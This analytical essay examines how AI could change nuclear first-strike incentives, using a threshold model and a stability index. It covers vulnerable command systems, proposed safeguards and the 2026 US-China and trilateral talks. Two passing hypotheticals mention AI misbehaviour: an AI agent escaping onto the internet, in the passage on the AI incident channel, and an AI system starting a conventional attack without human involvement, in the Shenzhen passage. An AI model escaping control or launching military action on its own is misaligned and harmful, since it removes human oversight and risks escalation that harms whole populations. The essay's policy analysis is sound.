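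More launchers can therefore make up for an attacker's better sensing if the attacker would still miss a fair share of them, no single breakthrough could expose them all, and their owner can build them before the attacker's system is ready. The owner also needs working communications, because orbiting interceptors are easiest to overwhelm when many missiles launch together, and surviving forces that had lost contact with their leaders would probably fire only a few at a time, if they fired at all.

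## When a command advantage gives a reason to strike first

Building launchers takes years, but a government that fears for its forces in a crisis may have only hours to choose between waiting and striking first with the weapons it already has. One side's advantage in sensing or command affects that choice for both sides.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, analysed the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think that. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can lead either man to shoot even if neither wants a fight, because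 shooting first is safer than being shot at first and neither can be sure the other will hold back.

This fear gives leaders a reason to strike first if they think an attack is likely enough. Let *F* be the state's loss in a nuclear war that it starts, and *S* its loss in a war in which the opponent strikes first. Let *p* be the chance, as the state's leaders see it, that the opponent will attack if they wait. Assume the state loses nothing if there is peace. Waiting then has an expected loss of *pS*, while striking first has a certain loss of *F*, so striking first looks better when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*.

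If *S* is 100 and *F* is 60, leaders would have to put the chance of an attack above 60 per cent before striking first seemed to offer lower expected losses than waiting. Better sensors and faster targeting might let them destroy more of the opponent's weapons before launch. If that cut *F* to 20, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. Peace would still be by far the best outcome, but leaders could have a reason to strike first even if they thought an attack was unlikely.

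Modest missile defences can have the same effect. Suppose a defence prevents 15 units of damage whoever strikes first. *F* then falls from 20 to 5 and *S* from 100 to 85, so the threshold drops from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

A government may also expect losses even if neither side strikes. If it is losing a conventional war, holding back might mean losing territory or power. If it puts that loss at 20, the threshold becomes (*F* − 20)/(*S* − 20), which is 50 per cent when *F* is 60. When *F* is 20, the threshold is zero, and any fear of attack would make striking first look like the smaller loss.

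Real leaders are probably more reluctant to strike first than the formula implies. They would be turning a possible catastrophe into a certain one, relying on an estimate of *F* that nobody has ever tested. The formula is more useful for judging whether a change strengthens or weakens the case for striking first than for predicting what a president would do.

Fear of attack can also reinforce itself, because each side's estimate of *p* depends on what it thinks the other side is thinking. Suppose each government sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack whatever happens. Otherwise, it expects the other to strike only if striking first seems less harmful than waiting, but it doesn't know exactly how much harm the other expects from a first strike. If it believes the other's *F* is between 30 and 90, a 10 per cent fear of attack gives the other no reason to strike, and *p* stays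 at 10 per cent.

Suppose that better counterforce weapons lower the range of *F* to between 5 and 65, with all values equally likely. A government with an *F* below 10 would strike even if its fear of attack were only 10 per cent. Allowing for that possibility raises *p* to 17.5 per cent. At that level, governments with a somewhat higher *F* would also strike, which raises *p* to about 29 per cent, then 46, then 71, and then 100, without either side moving a weapon. No government reasons through five rounds of this, but officials in a crisis do ask what the other side must be thinking, and when *F* is low, each answer increases their fear of a strike.

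### An index of first-strike stability

In 1989 Kent and Thaler proposed an index that combines the two sides' incentives. For each side they divided the cost of striking first by the cost of being struck first, and then they multiplied the two ratios. For states A and B:

index = (*F*ᴀ/*S*ᴀ) × (*F*ʙ/*S*ʙ)

Each ratio equals that side's threshold for pre-emption. The index is 1 if neither side gains by striking first, and it approaches zero as the gains grow. If both sides have an *F* of 60 and an *S* of 100, the index is 0.36. If *F* falls to 20 for one side, the index drops to 0.12, and if it falls to 20 for both, the index drops to 0.04. The values of *F* and *S* have to come from exchange models, so the index is no more reliable than those models.

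Multiplying the ratios can hide a dangerously low threshold on one side. Two thresholds of 30 per cent give an index of 0.09, but so do thresholds of 90 and 10 per cent, and the side with the 10 per cent threshold would strike at quite a low level of fear. The index also leaves out *p*, so Britain and France could have a very low index without anyone being worried by it.

### Four ways AI could change the incentives

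Suppose, using illustrative figures, that A and B both start with an *F* of 60 and an *S* of 100. If AI makes A's warning and communications more reliable, A's retaliation becomes more certain, so B's cost of striking first, *F*, rises to 90. If AI instead helps A find and destroy B's forces, A's *F* falls to 20. B's *S* rises to 120, because B would lose its forces along with everything else and have nothing left to bargain with.

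| | A's threshold | B's threshold | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| AI protects both sides' command | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| AI protects only A's command | 60% | 90% | 0.54 |
| AI helps A to disarm B | 20% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Each wrongly believes that the other can disarm it | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Protecting both sides' command systems is best, but protecting only A's still helps. B has less reason to attack, so A has less to fear, and the improvement doesn't reduce the retaliation A would face if it struck first. This kind of command advantage is therefore good for B, provided B can recognize it. B may not be able to, because a state that planned to strike first and survive a weak retaliation would also want hardened command posts and better warning, and B might conclude that A is planning to do so.

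When AI helps A to disarm B, B's threshold for striking first falls from 60 to 50 per cent, although its own weapons have not changed. B also knows that A would now strike if it saw a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, so B has good reason to think an attack more likely. Both changes give B, the weaker side, more reason to strike first.

In the last case nobody's capability has changed, and an index based on the true costs would still be 0.36. The danger comes entirely from mistaken beliefs. Each side expects to be attacked because it thinks its opponent has a threshold of 20 per cent. But neither thinks it can disarm the other, so both still expect a first strike to be ruinous. Deliberate pre-emption is therefore less likely than alerts and other precautions that frighten the opponent further. Better information could in principle end the scare, but a government cannot easily prove that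 it lacks a secret capability.

### What the weaker side can do besides striking

A government that fears a disarming strike has options between waiting and attacking. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, lists the main ones. The government can build more weapons if it has time, put its forces on higher alert, move them out of their bases, switch on its wartime communications, or let more people order a launch. Each of these steps makes the force harder to destroy but can also look like preparation for an attack.

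Suppose A has a threshold of 20 per cent and puts the chance of an attack by B at 15 per cent, so it waits. B then sends its launchers into the countryside. Hiding them well takes hours, after which A's *F* might be back at 60 and both sides would be safer. But if A sees the launchers leaving and raises its estimate to 25 per cent while most of them are still near their garrisons, it has a reason to strike at once. A state can reduce this danger by dispersing early, before a crisis becomes severe, or by keeping some launchers in the field all the time so that their movements are routine.

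Dispersal and predelegation tend to go together. Press points out that hidden launchers are still vulnerable to decapitation if only a few leaders in the capital can authorise their launch, so a state that disperses its forces also has to spread the ability to launch. A's estimate of *p* should then include the chance of an unauthorised attack, since a missile does the same damage whether or not its launch was authorised.

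Launch on warning is quicker to adopt than any of these, at least for a state that already has the sensors. It raises the attacker's *F* because its warheads may arrive at empty silos. But the attacker's safety then depends on the defender's warning system as well as its own, and a false alarm in either could start a nuclear war. A state whose weapons are mostly in silos is the most likely to think the added deterrence is worth that risk.

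A full pre-emptive strike is usually a terrible choice for the weaker side, which cannot disarm its opponent and would face huge retaliation. It makes sense only to leaders who are nearly sure an attack is coming and think they would be even worse off if they waited for it. The weaker side might be more tempted by a smaller step, such as attacking the satellites that track its launchers or using one nuclear weapon to try to shock the opponent into stopping. Either step would give the stronger side reason to think the main attack was about to follow.

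### When beliefs run ahead of capabilities

These choices depend on what leaders think AI can do, and they may come to believe it has an ability long before or long after it does. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that new technologies often go through a "hype period", in which people overrate them and stop looking for errors. Later there may be a "trust gap", in which the technology is better than people believe. The aim is to match people's trust in the technology to what it can actually do.

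In the threshold model, a hype period could lead a government to think its *F* is 20 when it is really 60. It would then be willing to strike once its fear reached 20 per cent, and would discover its mistake afterwards. The same hype could convince the other side that it was about to lose its own deterrent. A trust gap is less dangerous in a crisis, since leaders who underrate their own weapons have less reason to use them, but it could still leave a defender complacent about a real threat.

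Horowitz thinks a government's use of AI in its nuclear forces will depend mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after an attack. A government that fears losing its forces may hand more of its warning system to AI to gain a few minutes, while a confident one has no need to take chances with unproven software. He also expects AI to speed up conventional war, so leaders may fear losing before they have had time to think about nuclear weapons. That fear could push them towards launch on warning and predelegation. People in a hurry also rely more on intuition.

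There are good reasons to doubt that governments would be so reckless. Horowitz notes that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, and that a major obstacle to the American armed forces adopting AI has been how hard it is to validate. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. He accepts that there is hardly any evidence yet either way, because the use of AI in nuclear systems is so new.

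Project RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of a Western first strike, supports at least the first half of his argument. Physical limits make submarines and mobile missiles hard to track, so exaggerated fears about AI seem likely to arise before AI can actually help disarm a major power, if it ever can. A small nuclear state's fears, however, may be quite accurate.

### How a conventional war can reach nuclear command

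A state can also lose part of its nuclear command without a nuclear attack, and without any opponent intending it. This is the main argument of Press's 2019 essay, based on work with Keir Lieber. Since 1991, almost every major American military operation has begun with an intense air and missile campaign against air-defence radars, military communications and leaders. These campaigns have worked very well against states without nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, the same kind of campaign could damage NC3 in several ways.

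Many nuclear states use the same communications for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on conventional communications is also an attack on nuclear ones. Even where the systems are separate, American intelligence may mistake the purpose of a bunker, or damage to one network may spread to another. The generals and politicians targeted in a conventional campaign may also be the people who would authorise nuclear use. Press writes that striking them may amount to nuclear decapitation "whether intended or not".

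Even limited damage to a command system can cause alarm. An attacker trying to disarm an opponent would only need to slow its warning, decisions or communications long enough for other weapons to destroy its launchers. A few hours of jamming at the start of a conventional war could therefore look like the first step of a disarming strike, and the victim would have to judge which it was using the sensors and links that were failing.

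Command systems also have far fewer targets to hit than the weapons do. Press estimates that an attacker would have to hit about 500 targets to destroy American missiles, bombers and submarines in port, but the United States probably has only a few dozen critical NC3 sites. Poorer nuclear states have even fewer sites and less money to protect them. Press now thinks that leaving command out of the models he built with Lieber may have distracted readers from this greater vulnerability.

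The purpose of a state's nuclear weapons also affects how much damage to its command system it can tolerate. Retaliating against targets chosen in advance requires little more than a short order. Press argues that Russia, Pakistan and North Korea want to do more than this, because they rely on nuclear weapons to stop an opponent with stronger conventional forces. After days or weeks of bombing, they would have to know what was happening on the battlefield and which of their own weapons had survived. They would then have to plan a limited strike, get the order through, judge the result and negotiate. If they expected to lose the ability to do this, they might alert their forces or escalate while they still could.

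Press describes a mechanism that no case has fully tested. The American campaigns he cites were all against opponents that could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and a president fighting Russia or China would probably rule out some of the usual targets. But if an air-defence radar were spared because it might also serve nuclear warning, pilots would have to fly within its range, and commanders would be under pressure to drop such exceptions if they began losing aircraft. For this restraint to work, the opponent would also have to notice it and believe that it would last.

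Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack infrastructure linked to nuclear weapons, and claims that India already "launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan". He gives no evidence, and the public record supports only a weaker claim. On 10 May 2025 Indian missiles hit Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India's air force denied striking Kirana Hills, where outsiders suspect that Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows that India chose Nur Khan because of the nearby nuclear headquarters, or that autonomous weapons carried out the strike.

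The episode illustrates Press's argument better than Kimball's. The same day, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that one was planned. A ceasefire followed within hours. It is unclear whether the strike near the headquarters was connected to that announcement, but a Pakistani officer could not be sure at the time that an air base was the only target.

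### What the safeguards would change

Governments and outside experts have proposed many safeguards, which can be compared using the threshold model. To be useful, a safeguard must raise *F*, which makes a first strike less attractive, lower *S*, which makes being struck first less harmful, or lower *p*, the believed chance of an attack. Hardly any of the proposed safeguards affect *S*.

| Safeguard | Effect on *F* | Effect on *p* |
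|---|---|---|
| Pledges and laws on human control | none | slightly lower |
| UN resolutions | none | very little |
| Fail-safe reviews | none, or slightly higher | lower, if the opponent knows about them |
| Limits on attacking NC3 | higher, if states keep to them | lower in a conventional war |
| Slower launch postures | lower for an opponent facing silos, little change otherwise | lower |
| Crisis links | none | lower, if both sides use them |

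In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A defence law that Biden signed the next month set a US policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. These commitments address the risk of a machine launching by itself, which is only a small part of what leaders fear in a crisis. If A put the chance of an attack at 25 per cent, and one percentage point of that was the chance of an automated launch, a pledge that A fully believed would reduce its estimate to 24 per cent.

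Neither side can check the other's compliance, and the pledges do not cover AI advice. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable. He wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. If the opponent believed these reports, they could reduce *p* more than the pledge itself.

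The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Its resolutions are not binding, and several nuclear powers voted against this one, so it does little to reassure an opponent in a crisis, but it keeps the subject on the agenda. Horowitz mentions a less formal effort, a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that sixty countries have endorsed. He also suggests an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea.

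In a fail-safe review, a state looks for ways its own nuclear systems could cause a mistaken or unauthorised launch. The US Congress ordered one in 2021. Such reviews are among the easiest safeguards to defend, because a government can carry one out without negotiating with anyone and benefits even if its rivals do nothing. A review that also finds and repairs weak communication links makes retaliation more reliable and so raises the opponent's *F*. The details have to stay secret, however, so the opponent can learn that a review took place but not how well it went.

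Limits on attacking NC3 address Press's problem. If both sides kept to them, each could be more confident of being able to retaliate, and a conventional war would produce fewer false signs of a disarming strike. India and Pakistan have had a narrow agreement of this kind since 1988, under which they promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of them every January. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material but does not mention command posts, which a government would be reluctant to list. A limit would also be hard to keep where the same radio network serves nuclear missiles and tank brigades. States could help by separating the two systems, but this costs money and gives up the protection they get when an opponent fears hitting nuclear systems by mistake.

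Kimball also proposes automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For instance, a state could program its targeting software to block certain satellites or bunkers from a conventional target list without senior approval. This would reduce accidental attacks on NC3 even without a treaty, but it would not reassure an opponent much, because the owner could remove the restriction with a software change.

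Slower launch postures require more care. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. If a state stops launching on warning, its opponent no longer has to fear a launch caused by a false alarm, so *p* falls. But if most of the state's weapons are in silos, the opponent's *F* falls too, because the missiles will still be in their silos when the opponent's warheads arrive. Ending launch on warning is therefore safest for a state that has already made its submarines, mobile launchers and communications reliable. The United States is much better placed to make this change first than China, whose new silos would benefit most from early warning.

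Crisis links affect only *p*, but they can change it while a leader is deciding whether to strike. Suppose a president with a threshold of 20 per cent sees an alarming movement of launchers and puts the chance of an attack at 25 per cent. A phone call explaining the movement might lower that estimate to 15 per cent. The call would not remove the reason to strike if the threshold were 5 per cent, or if the president took the explanation for a trick. Measures that raise *F* are therefore more robust. If the other side's communications are reliable enough to keep a state's threshold at 60 per cent, its leaders can be badly frightened and poorly informed without having a reason to strike.

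### What the autumn 2026 talks produced

Most of the agreements governments reached in autumn 2026 were about communication, and nearly all still lacked details by early December. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhuanet's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

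Some compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. The channel could lower *p* in a missile crisis if it let China say within minutes that a warning program had malfunctioned, but it would do little if it were only for reporting that an AI agent had escaped onto the internet.

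CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

The military memorandum is the more relevant of the two to the danger Press describes, because confusion about nuclear command would probably begin in a conventional clash. The two countries' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, where officers discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). Two weeks later, disagreements within the American administration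 were slowing the talks, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Tserkovny, 2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting. The two sides had hoped to agree before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As he describes it, the agreement goes further than the Biden-Xi statement because it also covers conventional operations. That would be useful, since an AI system that started a conventional attack could damage NC3 long before anyone considered using nuclear weapons.

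The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but does not mention a military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how such an understanding would work. Because only one side has publicly described the agreement, an American planner could not safely assume that Chinese commanders have received new instructions.

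The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day has only two sentences on nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Those sentences set no timetable for the promised dialogue on nuclear risks, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

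There were small signs of progress on limiting arsenal sizes. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi did not repeat China's usual position that it will not negotiate until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up. He added that "you only need about ten", but said deep cuts would be hard for him.

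The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (these three plus Britain and France) had also met in New York in the week of 5 October to explain their doctrines to one another. None has published any result, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Three days into that week, an American official publicly repeated the charge that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020, in a presentation that several diplomats called confrontational.

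Earlier talks stopped when relations got worse, which is when the countries needed them most. The United States ended its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. China held one meeting on nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. American bombers are most likely to attack Chinese radars and command posts in a war over Taiwan. If either side suspended the crisis link in protest at the start of such a war, *p* would rise unchecked. The military memorandum should therefore require both sides to keep the link staffed during a dispute. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle this in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
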